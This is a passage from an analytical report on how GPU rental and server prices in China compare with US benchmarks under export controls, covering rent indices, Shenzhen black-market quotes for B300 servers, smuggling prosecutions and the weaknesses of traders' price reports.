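| October 2025 | 1.45–1.95 | 1.70 | 2.84 |
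| January 2026 | 1.50–2.05 | 1.78 | 2.82 |
| March 2026 | 2.00–2.70 | 2.35 | 2.80 |
| April 2026 | 2.10–2.70 | 2.40 | – |

The one-year rent rose by almost 40% between October 2025 and March 2026, recovering only about half of its decline since early 2023. Most observers had instead expected newer GPUs to make the four-year-old chip cheap.

Rents for Blackwell chips rose faster. Tunguz (2026), a venture investor, reports that the B200's rent on Ornn's index rose 114%, from $2.31 in early March to $4.95 in late April. The B300's rent on Liquid Compute's index rose 70%, from $4.55 in November 2025 to $7.72 at the end of October 2026. Liquid Compute's chief executive, Ronit Jain, told The Business Times that the price had been falling during October, so the peak was probably higher.

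SemiAnalysis attributes the rise in early 2026 mainly to demand. Coding agents and other programs that call a model many times per task were using far more computing power, as were image and video generators. AI companies had also raised a great deal of money to spend on GPUs. Supply also tightened. Contract prices for some memory chips were on course to reach four to five times their level of a year earlier, and server makers raised their prices by more than their costs had risen. Some data-center operators then delayed or abandoned projects, which kept GPUs off the rental market. Customers had already booked all the capacity due to open before August or September.

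Tunguz adds that jumps in B200 rents coincided with the release of major AI models. The releases may have caused the jumps, but companies release models so often that some would coincide with price jumps by chance. Neither account of the boom depends on US export controls.

### Why rents for the same GPU disagree

SemiAnalysis reports that the composite H100 index slipped from $2.84 to $2.80 between October 2025 and March 2026, while the one-year rent rose by almost 40%. Much of the difference arises because providers of on-demand capacity rarely change their posted prices and let the share of rented machines vary instead. Once every machine is taken, the posted price can stay the same even though nobody can rent a GPU at that price. SemiAnalysis recorded on-demand H100 rents of $2.20 to $3.00 in January 2026 and no available capacity from February to April. For on-demand capacity, it considers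 the share of machines in use a better sign of demand than the price.

Customers may also pay less than the advertised rate. In mid-October 2026, the H100 rented for $2.74 an hour according to a neocloud transaction index, while the median of 36 advertised rates was $3.53, or 29% more (EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026)). Comparing a price paid in China with the advertised rate would therefore understate the Chinese premium.

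In a calm market, a longer commitment earns a discount because the provider no longer risks an idle machine. In early 2025, a one-year H100 contract cost about a third less than on-demand rental. A shortage can reverse the discount. In April, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that long contracts were not always cheaper in Silicon Data's estimates of future rents, because some companies would pay extra to be sure of having GPUs later. Among the shortest commitments, SemiAnalysis heard of customers competing to pay $14 an hour for interruptible B200s at AWS, while Ornn's B200 index was below $5 throughout that spring.

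Spot, contract and posted prices also move at different times. Tunguz estimates that spot rents lead contract rents by about 90 days, while SemiAnalysis finds that posted prices often change only after contract prices have. The two claims are compatible if spot prices move first, contract prices second and posted prices last. But the 90-day estimate fits early 2026 poorly, because one-year H100 rents rose by about a third between January and March, before most of the rise in spot B200 rents. That comparison is inconclusive because the chips differ, but one investor's estimate is too little evidence to justify shifting a price series by three months.

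Average rents can also shift because the GPUs being averaged change. AIMultiple, a technology research site, reports that the median on-demand rent for its newest group of GPUs rose from $2.12 in October 2024 to $5.45 in November 2026. Part of this increase comes from adding more powerful chips, such as the B200 and B300, which were not yet on the market in October 2024.

Benchmarks can disagree enough to reverse a conclusion. Liquid Compute put the B300 at $7.19 an hour on November 24, 2026. Four days later, EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) gave an "implied" rent of $10.85. If a B300 had cost $9.00 an hour in China that week, Chinese customers would have been paying 25% more than the first benchmark and 17% less than the second.

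### Comparing like with like

Futures traders face a version of the same problem. Finance Magnates' *CFTC Plans AI Compute Derivatives Consultation as CME Targets October 5* points out that a company cannot hedge well with an index that does not track the capacity it uses. A comparison between China and the rest of the world should use rents that match in six respects.

Using a similar GPU's rental price as a stand-in is risky because the price gap between models changes. On Ornn's index, the B200 cost $0.28 an hour more than the H200 in November 2025 and $1.80 more in April 2026. Mixing indices is worse, because an analyst in March 2026 could have compared Ornn's $2.31 for the B200 with SemiAnalysis's $2.35 for the H100 and concluded that the newer, much faster chip was cheaper.

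The price of a one-year contract in Shenzhen should be compared with one-year contract prices elsewhere. The signing date also matters, because SemiAnalysis found H100 customers renewing at the rates they had agreed two or three years earlier. Prepayment matters less, because providers commonly ask for about 25% of a one-year contract in advance, which adds only 1–2% to the cost at 10% interest.

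Training a large model requires many servers with fast links between them, so a single GPU from an online marketplace is no substitute. Large groups of GPUs are also harder to find. When SemiAnalysis looked for 64 H100s or H200s in early 2026, half the providers it asked were sold out. The CF Benchmarks index measures the rent of single GPUs, so it is a poor comparison for the rent of a Chinese training cluster.

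**Service level.** Interruptible capacity is worth less than a guaranteed machine. A bare server, on which the customer installs and runs everything, should also cost less than one with software and technical support.

The Chinese rent and the benchmark rent should either both include tax or both exclude it. If the customer can reclaim the tax, the comparison should exclude it.

A customer on a contract pays for every hour, whether or not they use the GPU. In January 2026, the midpoint price of an H100 was $1.78 an hour on a one-year contract and $2.60 on demand, so the contract was cheaper only for customers who used the GPU more than about 68% of the time. Two firms paying the same contract rate can therefore have quite different costs per hour of use.

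Suppose a provider in Shanghai had asked $22,000 a month for an H100 server in March 2026, on a one-year contract and including 6% tax. Dividing by 5,840 GPU-hours a month gives $3.77 per GPU-hour, or $3.55 without the tax. The pre-tax price is 51% above the midpoint of the one-year rents that SemiAnalysis collected, 32% above the top of their range and 78% above the bottom. It is 27% above the composite index. The one-year rents are the right comparison for a one-year contract, and an estimate of the premium should give the whole range, because we can't know where in it the Shanghai customer's rent would have fallen in the United States.

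### When the benchmark moves

Even a well-chosen benchmark can change the gap by itself. Take Ornn's B200 rents and a hypothetical Chinese rent of $3.50 in early March 2026. The Chinese customer pays $1.19 more than the benchmark of $2.31, a premium of 52%. By late April, the benchmark is $4.95. The gap then depends on what has happened to the Chinese rent:

| Chinese rent in late April | Ratio to benchmark | Difference per GPU-hour |
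|---|---|---|
| $3.50, unchanged | 0.71 | −$1.45 |
| $6.14, up by the same number of dollars | 1.24 | +$1.19 |
| $7.50, up by the same percentage | 1.52 | +$2.55 |

In the first case, a 52% premium has become a 29% discount in less than two months, even though the Chinese customer pays the same price as before, no rule has changed, and no additional chips have entered China. A reader who saw only the premium and the discount might wrongly conclude that the controls had collapsed.

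The ratio and the dollar difference always match on whether there is a premium or a discount, but their trends can differ. If the Chinese rent is $6.14, the dollar gap is unchanged but the percentage premium has fallen from 52% to 24%. If the rent is $7.50, the percentage is unchanged but the dollar gap has more than doubled. As with server prices, the dollar difference is the better measure if the controls add a fixed cost, and the ratio is better if the added cost grows with the value of the chips.

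A simple calculation separates the two causes of a change in the ratio:

new ratio ÷ old ratio = (new Chinese rent ÷ old Chinese rent) ÷ (new benchmark ÷ old benchmark)

For the unchanged rent of $3.50, the right-hand side is 1 ÷ 2.14, so the fall in the ratio is due entirely to the benchmark. A reported premium is therefore of little use without the two rents used to calculate it.

Flat rents in China during a worldwide boom would still need explaining, because owners there can normally charge more when offshore rental becomes more expensive. The cause might be weak local demand or contracts signed before the boom.

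The controls can also move the benchmark. Jain attributes the 7% fall in B300 rents in November 2026 to Asian data centers that had lost Chinese customers and were offering their machines to American ones. If the Chinese rent had stayed at $9.00, that fall would have raised the measured premium from 17% to 25%. An index that covers only US providers would also be affected, because the Asian data centers compete for the same American customers.

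## Traders' quotes for servers inside China

No index covers purchases of restricted GPUs inside China. Reporters instead ask traders, most of them in Shenzhen, what a card or server costs that week. Nearly all the traders are anonymous, and most of the figures are asking prices.

### Cards and servers from 2023 to 2025

The early trade was in single cards. Ye, Kirton and Lin (2023) reported for Reuters, in *Inside China's underground market for high-end Nvidia AI chips*, that two vendors in Huaqiangbei, Shenzhen's electronics district, offered A100s at $20,000 each, double the usual price. A Hong Kong start-up was quoted about $19,150, with no warranty or support. Ten vendors said they could easily get a few A100s, but only one could get the newer H100. The buyers were mostly start-ups, researchers and app developers, so the doubled price applied to purchases of a few cards. Large firms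 were buying the A800 and H800 legally.

A year later, the Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors advertising openly, some of them offering eight-GPU servers for about $300,000, according to Semafor's *China's underground AI chip market* (2024). In September 2024, the Financial Times reported H100 cards at $23,000 to $30,000 in Huaqiangbei and $31,000 to $33,000 online, according to TrendForce's *China Bypasses Restrictions to Acquire NVIDIA Chips* (2024). The highest online price was 43% above the lowest Huaqiangbei price, so asking prices for nominally the same product varied widely even within one report.

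A server with eight H100s cost as much as 3.2 million yuan after the US tightened its export rules in October 2023. By September 2024, the price had fallen by 22%, to about 2.5 million yuan ($350,000), because the servers had become easier to get.

The best-documented price dates from July 2025. The Financial Times examined dozens of sales contracts and company filings and spoke to people with direct knowledge of the deals, according to OODA Loop's *Nvidia AI chips worth $1bn smuggled to China after Trump export controls*. A server with eight B200s cost 3 million to 3.5 million yuan ($420,000 to $490,000), about 50% above the standard price, DIGITIMES reports. A 50% premium across that range would put the US price between $280,000 and $327,000. One distributor, Gate of the Era, reportedly sold several hundred such servers for nearly $400 million. That total implies roughly 820 to 950 servers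 at the reported prices, which is consistent with the reported number sold, and few later quotes can be checked this way.

### The B300 server in 2026

The B300 server, which began shipping in September 2025, has the longest Chinese price series of any single Blackwell machine. Four industry sources told Reuters that it cost about 4 million yuan in late 2025 and about 7 million ($1 million) by the end of April 2026 (Pan, Mo and Chen, 2026). Two of them put the US price at about $500,000, rising to $550,000. At Reuters' exchange rate of 6.83 yuan to the dollar, the Chinese price rose from 17% to 86% above the US price.

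If the starting price of 4 million yuan included China's 13% value-added tax (VAT) on ordinary imports, the price before tax was only about 4% above the American one. On these figures, the ban raised the price for a Shenzhen buyer very little at the end of 2025, although the buyer also lost Nvidia's support.

In June 2026, several chip traders told the Financial Times that the price had passed 8 million yuan, up from 4 million six months earlier (OODA Loop's *Nvidia’s banned AI chips double in price on China’s black market*). Older A100 servers rose from about 200,000 yuan in late 2025 to as much as 600,000, according to Tom's Hardware's *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown*. The RTX 6000 Pro, a restricted workstation card that start-ups use to run language models, rose from about 50,000 yuan to as much as 130,000.

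Industry insiders told the technology site Leiphone that a B300 server had cost a little over 4 million yuan after the Spring Festival in February and more than 12 million by early August. Sellers had begun changing their prices daily instead of weekly, according to Leiphone's *B300半年涨三倍* (2026). The magazine Caijing (财经杂志) reported quotes above 15 million yuan in September and above 17 million on October 10.

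In November, Downing reported a price of $2.8 million, and Ferreira reported one of up to $3.4 million. In early December, the South China Morning Post reported $3 million, according to 方.

| Date of price | Hardware | Price in China | Who gave it | Outlet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | A100 card | $20,000 | Two Shenzhen vendors | Reuters (Ye and colleagues) |
| July 2024 | Server with eight high-end GPUs | About $300,000 | Some of more than 70 distributors | Wall Street Journal, via Semafor |
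| September 2024 | H100 card | $23,000–30,000; online $31,000–33,000 | Industry sources and online sellers | Financial Times, via TrendForce |
| September 2024 | H100 server | 2.5 million yuan | Not stated | Financial Times, via TrendForce |
| July 2025 | B200 server | 3–3.5 million yuan | Dozens of contracts, filings, people close to the deals | Financial Times, via DIGITIMES |
| Late 2025 | B300 server | About 4 million yuan | Four industry sources, looking back | Reuters (Pan and colleagues) |
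| April 2026 | B300 server | About 7 million yuan | The same four | Reuters (Pan and colleagues) |
| April 2026 | B300 server | 5.5–7 million yuan | Several people in the trade, looking back | 财经杂志 |
| June 2026 | B300 server | Over 8 million yuan | Multiple traders | Financial Times, via OODA Loop |
| June 2026 | A100 server | Up to 600,000 yuan | Chip traders | Financial Times, via Tom's Hardware |
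| August 2026 | B300 server | Over 12 million yuan | Several industry insiders | Leiphone |
| September 2026 | B300 server | Over 15 million yuan | Several people in the trade | 财经杂志 |
| October 2026 | B300 server | Over 17 million yuan | Not stated | 财经杂志 |
| Early November 2026 | B300 server | $2.8 million | Not stated | Downing |
| Late November 2026 | B300 server | Up to $3.4 million | Sellers in Shenzhen | Ferreira |
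| Early December 2026 | B300 server | $3 million (over 20 million yuan) | Three resellers | South China Morning Post, via 方 |

The premium on new hardware shrank for more than two years before it jumped. It was about 100% for an A100 card in 2023, 50% for a B200 server in mid-2025 and perhaps 17% for a B300 server at the end of that year. The comparison is loose because small buyers of single cards pay retail prices. But the decline fits the trade's growth from ten vendors with a few cards each to distributors who sold servers by the hundred.

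By late 2025 an A100 cost less than a fifth of its 2023 price, at about $3,700 per GPU, or 200,000 yuan for a server with the usual eight. Charlie Chai, an analyst in Shanghai, had told Ye and colleagues in 2023 that the premium could collapse once start-ups left the market, but much of the fall was due to the chip's ordinary ageing. The price tripled in 2026, to about $11,000 for an A100 bought as part of a server, which was still only a little over half of what vendors had asked in 2023.

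### The American price

The late-2026 premium depends heavily on the US price of a B300 server. The Financial Times put that price at about $400,000 in June, while the Reuters sources said $550,000 in April. 财经杂志 also gives $550,000, as the factory price. Another published range is $500,000 to $600,000, which matches the fivefold to sixfold markup Ferreira reports. The highest published range is $770,000 to $1.2 million.

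Applied to the same Chinese quote of $3 million, these figures give very different results:

| US price of a B300 server | Chinese price as a multiple | Premium |
|---|---|---|
| $400,000 | 7.5 | 650% |
| $500,000–600,000 | 5.0–6.0 | 400–500% |
| $550,000 | 5.5 | 445% |
| $770,000–1.2 million | 2.5–3.9 | 150–290% |

The multiple can range from 2.5 to 7.5 even if the Chinese quote stays at $3 million. If the quote also varies between the $2.8 million and $3.4 million reported in November, the range widens to 2.3–8.5. Tax has a smaller effect. If the $3 million includes VAT, removing it lowers the multiple from 5.5 to about 4.8.

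Some of the American prices probably aren't comparable with each other. A factory price leaves out the dealer's margin, and a list price may be higher than what a large customer pays. Memory became much more expensive during 2026, so prices should be higher late in the year than in the spring, and servers with more memory should have risen most. If so, the $400,000 figure is too low a benchmark for December, and the multiple of 7.5 is the least credible in the table. A multiple of 2.5 requires a US buyer to pay $1.2 million, more than twice the April price. That would be reasonable for a small buyer who needs a fully equipped machine immediately, the kind of buyer who also pays a Shenzhen spot price.

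The late-2025 premium also depends on which US price is used. With the Financial Times' US price of $400,000, a server at 4 million yuan was 46% more expensive in China, compared with 17% using the Reuters figures. Taking the starting premium from Reuters and the final one from the Financial Times would exaggerate the increase.

### How much the crackdown explains

Traders link the rise to a prosecution. On March 19, 2026, US prosecutors charged Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro, and two other people with conspiring to divert American-assembled servers to China. The authorities arrested Liaw and one co-defendant, and the third remained a fugitive (US Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*). Singh, Freifeld and Nellis reported for Reuters that the case concerned at least $2.5 billion of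 technology and that Supermicro was not a defendant. At $500,000 each, $2.5 billion would buy 5,000 servers, so if the allegations are true, losing this one supply route could have been enough to raise the price.

Other cases followed the same pattern on a smaller scale. US prosecutors charged three people with conspiring to smuggle chips worth millions of dollars through Thailand (US Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring to Smuggle*). In August, prosecutors in Keelung, Taiwan, charged nine people over alleged illegal exports of B300 servers to China (PBS's *Taiwan charges 9 over illegal AI server exports to China*). The alleged scheme involved 130 servers, and the defendants included one employee of Nvidia's Taiwan unit and two of Supermicro's, according to the Taipei Times (2026). 财经杂志 reports that one company allegedly posed as the final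 user and bought the servers in three batches, another advanced the money, and a firm set up in Japan served as a transit point.

The timing supports the traders' explanation for the spring price increase. Leiphone's insiders put the price at a little over 4 million yuan after the Spring Festival, and Reuters put it at 7 million by the end of April, so most of that increase came in the weeks around the indictment. But prices may have started to climb earlier. Pan and colleagues date the start of the rise to early 2026, and Digital Today (2026) reports that supplies through third countries began to run short in January. That could still be an effect of enforcement, which the US had tightened at the end of 2025.

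The March case does not explain the later price increases well. Losing one route should raise the price once, and the price should then level off or fall as traders find other routes. H100 server prices followed this pattern in 2024. The B300 price instead rose by about half between June and early August and kept climbing through the autumn. Either the authorities kept closing routes faster than traders could open them, or something else was also pushing prices up.

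Chinese demand is the most obvious candidate. Morgan Stanley, quoted by Pan and colleagues, estimated that Chinese AI models' share of global usage rose from 5% to 32% in the year to March 2026. Three Chinese developers reported that usage of their models had grown six- or sevenfold since December. Leiphone reported a rumour that one large company in eastern China was trying to buy perhaps more than 10,000 B300 servers and had told some suppliers to limit their sales to a rival. If the rumour is roughly right, that company alone wanted about twice as many servers as the whole Supermicro case would represent. Some of the demand in Shenzhen is foreign. One vendor said he also sold to Russians and Iranians, according to *US moves to ‘close off indirect access’ as Nvidia B300s hit resale* (Stan, 2026).

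The elasticity formula shows why the price is not enough to separate these causes. The Chinese price rose by 75% between late 2025 and April 2026. If the elasticity of demand is 1, either a 43% fall in supply or a 75% increase in demand would produce that rise on its own. At an elasticity of 0.5, a 24% fall in supply or a 32% increase in demand would be enough. Any of these is plausible for that spring. At an elasticity of 1, the fivefold rise to December could come from an 80% fall in supply, a fivefold increase in demand, or many combinations of smaller changes.

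Beijing's block on the H200 also pushed buyers towards smuggled B300s, and the Reuters sources attributed the spring increase partly to uncertainty about the H200. The first H200 deliveries, in August, are a weak test of this explanation. B300 quotes still rose from above 12 million yuan that month to above 17 million in October. The shipments may have been too small to affect prices, or buyers may have wanted Blackwell chips for work that the H200 does less efficiently.

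More expensive memory should raise the US price as well. Between late 2025 and April 2026 the US price rose by 10% in the Reuters figures, while the ratio of the Chinese price to it rose by 59%. Memory and other worldwide causes therefore explain only a small part of the spring increase. For the whole period to December, the answer depends again on the benchmark:

| US price in December, from $500,000 in late 2025 | Rise in the US price | Remaining rise, specific to China |
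|---|---|---|
| $550,000 | 1.1 times | 4.7 times |
| $770,000 | 1.5 times | 3.3 times |
| $1.2 million | 2.4 times | 2.1 times |

The two numbers in each pair multiply to roughly the fivefold rise in the Chinese price. Even with the highest US price, the Chinese price doubled relative to the US price.

Most of the A100 servers on sale in 2026 had probably been in China for some time, so supplying them involved no new legal risk for smugglers. Their price still tripled, while the B300's doubled. Shenzhen resellers say that buyers who cannot find a B300 have to settle for an H200, H100 or A100, according to 方. The owners of old servers were therefore collecting scarcity rent, and much of the B300's price is probably scarcity rent too. Brokers' fees appear to be tiny. One broker interviewed by 财经杂志 hoped to earn about 33,500 yuan a server, roughly 0.2% of a 17-million-yuan price.

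The US ban is the main reason the gap exists, but the gap's growth during 2026 is harder to explain. Enforcement very probably contributed in March and April. How much it contributed after that is unknown.

### Weaknesses of the quotes

A quote is useful only if the server is actually available. 财经杂志 followed a broker who flew to Shenzhen in August after hearing that 1,000 B300 servers were in stock there. One evening he waited outside a hotel with 40 or 50 other middlemen, and after two months he had not completed a deal. With that many middlemen, dozens of quotes can refer to the same server. Leiphone learned of three or four cases in which sellers had no servers and made offers to get information about buyers' finances and computing plans. Sellers who don't intend to deliver can quote any price. The broker 财经杂志 followed also met buyers with forged bank statements, so the number of people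 asking for B300s is a poor measure of demand too.

Even a genuine quote may not be the full price. The broker eventually found an owner with one B300 in a warehouse near the Hong Kong border, but the owner would sell it only to a buyer who also signed for eight more servers to be delivered later, so the cost of that machine includes the risk on the later order.

Sellers also benefit when buyers expect prices to rise, because customers who fear a higher price next week haggle less today. Many of the traders who speak to reporters hold stock or are looking for customers. Buyers have the opposite interest but rarely talk to the press, partly because many Chinese technology companies fear US sanctions. Published quotes are therefore likely to be too high. This matters less for the trend if sellers exaggerated about as much in late 2025 as in late 2026, but they may well have exaggerated more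 in the later period, when the shortage made high prices easier to believe.

In September 2026, 财经杂志 saw a contract for B300 servers at 10.3 million yuan each, including tax, with delivery some weeks later. Spot quotes, for immediate delivery, were above 15 million yuan at the time. Without VAT and at 6.7 yuan to the dollar, the contract price was about 2.5 times the US price of $550,000, and the spot quote was about 3.6 times the US price.

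Sellers' defaults explain a good part of that difference. Suppose a seller agrees in advance to deliver a server for 7 million yuan, and by delivery the spot price is 13 million. If he breaks the contract and pays a 30% penalty of 2.1 million, he still earns 3.9 million more by selling to someone else. The broker who gave this example said that the B300s on the spot market had all come from broken contracts. If so, the spot price applies to only a small part of the trade, while larger buyers sign for less and accept the risk of not getting their servers. A server with guaranteed delivery probably cost somewhere between the two prices.

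Differences in tax treatment can also make prices appear to rise. A seller told 财经杂志 in early August that a B300 for later delivery cost $1.35 million in Shenzhen, or 9.06 million yuan. The September contract price, which includes tax, was 14% higher at 10.3 million yuan. If the August price excluded tax, adding 13% VAT would bring it to 10.24 million yuan and account for almost the whole increase.

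OODA Loop, Tom's Hardware, Il Sole 24 Ore and TechSpot's *Nvidia's banned AI servers are selling for $1.1 million* all took the June price of about $1.1 million from the same Financial Times interviews, so they count as one observation. Interviewees may also share a source for their prices. *THE NVIDIA AI GPU BLACK MARKET* (2025), an investigation by the American hardware-review outlet Gamers Nexus, found each interviewee through the previous one. This is a sensible way to get into a secretive trade, but people who know each other are also likely to have heard the same price. The four sources behind the Reuters figure might have different suppliers, or they might all read the same chat group.

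The Financial Times gives the price of a DGX B300, the server Nvidia sells under its own name. Other reports mention only "a B300 server", which could come from Supermicro or another maker. The September contract specifies a "3T" version, which probably means three terabytes of ordinary memory, and a version with less would be cheaper. Some articles call the eight-GPU machine a "rack". PC Gamer's *Financial Times report suggests chip smugglers shifted an alleged $1 billion worth* describes such a rack as about the size of a large suitcase, so it is clearly one server. Nvidia also sells true racks, which are as tall as a wardrobe and hold 72 GPUs. Confusing the two would make the price per GPU wrong by a factor of nine.

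Currency conversions add errors. Tom's Hardware converts 600,000 yuan to $82,000 in its headline and $67,000 in its text, but the amount is about $88,000 at the Reuters rate. The $67,000 figure implies nearly 9 yuan to the dollar, which is close to the rate for the British pound, so someone may have converted to pounds by mistake. Digital Today made a larger error, converting 7 million yuan to roughly 160 million won, about a tenth of the correct amount. The yuan price is safer to use whenever a report provides one.

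Reporters also have trouble confirming what is for sale. Fraud was already common in 2023, when vendors warned Ye and colleagues about refurbished chips sold as A100s. The broker in the *Caijing* (财经杂志) story had to leave his phone outside before he could see the B300 near the border. The Washington Post visited sellers in Shenzhen in November 2026 but could not authenticate the hardware, and a viewing required a deposit. Its visit is good evidence that people in Shenzhen offer B300 servers at these prices, but weaker evidence that the servers are genuine or that anyone pays that much.

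### The dispute over police drug prices

Economists have had a similar argument about illegal drugs. Much of the research on American drug prices uses STRIDE, a database of purchases by undercover agents and informants. Horowitz (2001), in *Should the DEA's STRIDE Data Be Used for Economic Analyses of Markets for Illegal Drugs?*, argued against this because agents buy drugs to build criminal cases, so their purchases are not a representative sample of the market. He also found that the federal Drug Enforcement Administration and the Washington, D.C., police had recorded different prices for cocaine in the same city. If the recorded price depends on which agency made the purchase, a change over time may only mean that the agencies changed how they work.

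Arkes and colleagues (2008) replied in *Why the DEA STRIDE Data are Still Useful for Understanding Drug Markets*. They accepted that the purchases were a convenience sample of whatever agents happened to collect, but they disputed the difference between agencies and argued that most of the other problems came from careless use of the data. The price per gram is different for a gram bought on the street and a kilogram bought from a wholesaler, and buyers pay for the purity they expect, which may differ from what they get. Once researchers separate the levels of the trade and adjust for purity, the price series become consistent and can be checked against other evidence.

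Horowitz's objection applies even more strongly to GPU quotes. STRIDE contains many thousands of completed purchases, with a laboratory test of each sample. The B300 series consists of about ten published figures, mostly for servers that nobody examined. These are too few observations to adjust statistically for differences between sellers.

The remedy proposed by Arkes and colleagues still works in part. An analyst can separate spot quotes from other quotes, and prices for single servers from those for wholesale lots, which one trader told *Caijing* start at 128 machines. An analyst can also check whether reporters who worked separately heard similar prices. Reuters and the Financial Times both reported 4 million yuan for late 2025, and Reuters' 7 million for April 2026 is at the top of the range that *Caijing*'s reporters heard. Shared contacts could explain some of this agreement, but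 the three newsrooms are unlikely to have relied entirely on the same traders.

On this evidence, the asking price of a B300 server in China roughly quintupled between late 2025 and December 2026. If buyers in December paid a quarter less than the asking price, they paid nearly four times as much as a year before. The September contract price, the lowest well-documented figure from that autumn, was more than two and a half times the late-2025 price. None of the errors described above is large enough to turn the rise into a fall, but the exact premium over the US price is much less certain.

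## Rental quotes inside China and the end of the discount

In September 2024, four small cloud providers in China charged about $6 an hour for a server with eight A100s, while small American vendors charged about $10 for the same setup. Ryan McMorrow and Eleanor Olcott got these prices from companies and customers for a Financial Times article, reproduced in technology24foryou's *Nvidia's AI chips are cheaper to rent in China than US* (2024). The prices work out to about $0.75 per GPU-hour in China and $1.25 in the United States, a 40% discount almost two years after the first controls. *Nvidia's AI Chips Are Cheaper In China Than the US* (Low, 2024) quotes the reporters' sources, who took the low rents as a sign that Nvidia chips were plentiful in China and that buyers were getting around the rules.

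The same article contained a second Chinese price. Alibaba and ByteDance charged two to four times as much as the small firms, or roughly $12 to $24 an hour, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's AI GPUs are cheaper to rent in China*. Amazon's AWS charged $15 to $32. The sign of the price gap depends on which sellers the analyst compares:

| Seller in China | Seller in the US | Chinese rent relative to US rent |
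|---|---|---|
| Small provider, $6 | Small provider, $10 | 40% lower |
| Small provider, $6 | AWS, $15–32 | 60–81% lower |
| Large cloud, $12–24 | Small provider, $10 | 20–140% higher |
| Large cloud, $12–24 | AWS, $15–32 | From 63% lower to 60% higher |

The large Chinese clouds also gave discounts that brought their rents into line with AWS's. Comparing small providers with each other is the fairest of the four comparisons because their services are the most similar. But a large Chinese company that would only rent from Alibaba did not get the 40% discount.

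The two groups also got their chips in different ways. According to TrendForce, a source told the Financial Times that large companies were reluctant to use smuggled chips because of compliance concerns, while smaller providers worried less. The small providers' lower rent is therefore closer to a gray-market price than the large companies' rent.

### Why A100s were cheap to rent

Plentiful smuggled hardware does not fully explain the discount, because smuggled chips cost more in China than abroad. Shenzhen traders were asking more for an H100 than the official price, which Tom's Hardware puts at $20,000 to $23,000, and A100s sold online at slight markups. Nobody would plan to pay more than an American for a machine and then rent it out for 40% less. Either the owners had bought their A100s cheaply, perhaps legally before October 2022, or rents had fallen since they bought them.

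There is good evidence that rents fell. Caiwei Chen reported for MIT Technology Review in March 2025 that many data centers from the recent building boom stood empty. Chinese news outlets put the unused share of newly built computing capacity at up to 80%, according to AIwire's *China's Race to Build AI Datacenters Has Hit a Wall* (2025). One project manager told Chen that two data centers he knew of were struggling to attract investment and had to sell surplus GPUs. "Everyone seems to be selling, but there aren't many buyers," he said, as quoted by TechSpot. Owners in that position had reason to accept almost any rent. The 80% figure probably covers many machines without restricted GPUs, but even a much smaller surplus would push rents down.

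Cheap electricity explains much less of the $4 gap. SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA B300* puts the total power draw of a B300, which uses far more power than an A100, at 1.9 kilowatts. Eight B300s draw 15.2 kilowatts, which costs $1.52 an hour at an assumed 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. Even if an A100 server used that much power, free electricity would account for less than 40% of the gap. If electricity in China were 4 cents per kilowatt-hour cheaper, the saving would be at most $0.61 an hour.

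Power may have mattered more through the number of data centers it allowed China to build. After touring Chinese AI sites, the technology analyst Rui Ma reported that people there treat power for data centers as a "solved problem" (Fortune, 2025). According to eMarketer's summary of Chen's article, some operators built for the subsidized electricity or state-backed loans and never meant to run AI. Many centers also went up in remote regions with cheap power, too far from customers who needed fast responses, so their service is worse as well as cheaper.

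Service quality probably explains most of the price difference between small and large Chinese providers. Its role in the gap with small American vendors is less clear, because they also offered basic configurations. Chinese customers may have been less certain that their provider would stay in business or could replace a broken GPU without Nvidia's help, but no one has estimated how much that affected prices.

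Government subsidies also make rental quotes harder to interpret. TechPowerUp reports that an earlier Financial Times article described computing vouchers worth $140,000 to $280,000 for Chinese start-ups training language models. A voucher reduces what the start-up pays without reducing the quoted rent, and may raise the quote by adding demand. The same article blamed a shortage of AI chips and said that Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance were keeping most of their servers for themselves. Large clouds can be short of capacity while data centers elsewhere sit empty if the empty ones are in the wrong place or poorly built.

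Overbuilding best explains the discount, and smuggling was one of the ways the surplus machines arrived. The discount was good evidence that Chinese firms could get A100s for ordinary work in 2024, but weak evidence about access to newer chips, because some of the A100s probably predated the controls.

### H100 rents since the boom

The H100 is a better test, since Nvidia launched it in the year the controls began. According to Chen, an eight-GPU H100 server rented for 75,000 yuan a month in early 2025, down from a peak of about 180,000. Rents then fell further before rising again. TrendForce's *NVIDIA H100 Rentals in China Reportedly Up 20%–30% as Token Demand Surges* (2026) cites a source at a Chinese server company who put the usual range at 50,000 to 60,000 yuan before the latest rise, with occasional deals below 50,000. The same source put the range at 80,000 to 90,000 yuan in April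 2026.

Shanghai Metals Market (SMM), a company that reports metal prices, began regularly publishing Chinese GPU rents in July 2026. SMM's *Two buyers each seek 128 H100 units; suppliers question authenticity* (2026) gives rents of 75,000 to 80,000 yuan for H100 servers available immediately. In August, a data center in Zhejiang asked 76,000 yuan with a one-year minimum, according to SMM's *H200 price rises to 140,000 yuan/month* (2026).

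| Period | H100 server in China, yuan per month | Dollars per GPU-hour | US one-year contract, midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak of the boom | About 180,000 | 4.28 | 3.05 (first half of 2023) |
| Early 2025 | 75,000 | 1.78 | 1.95 |
| Before the 2026 rise | 50,000–60,000 | 1.21–1.45 | 1.70 (October 2025) |
| April 2026 | 80,000–90,000 | 2.01–2.26 | 2.40 |
| July 2026 | 75,000–80,000 | 1.92–2.04 | 2.40 |

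The conversions use 7.2 yuan to the dollar up to early 2025, 7.1 later that year, 6.83 in April 2026 and 6.7 from July. The US figure for July comes from 中财网's *算力租赁量价齐升 估值重估窗口已开启* (2026) and may repeat the April figure.

At the peak, an H100 rented for about 40% more in China than on a US one-year contract. By early 2025 it rented for 9% less, and by the autumn for about 22% less. The 2024 discount was a phase that followed a premium, and the fall in rents hurt anyone who bought at the peak. A server bought for 3.2 million yuan in late 2023 would have earned back its price in 18 months at a rent of 180,000 yuan a month, but would have needed 43 months at 75,000 yuan.

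The size of the 2026 rise is uncertain. TrendForce's headline gives 20% to 30%, but the midpoint of the new range is 55% above that of the old one. The new range includes rack costs, which the old one may leave out. If the true rise was 20% to 30%, rack costs would account for 13,500 to 19,000 yuan of the April rent, and the discount to the US would be larger than the table shows.

SMM's rents also include 13% VAT. Without the tax, the July range is $1.70 to $1.81 per GPU-hour, about a quarter below the US contract.

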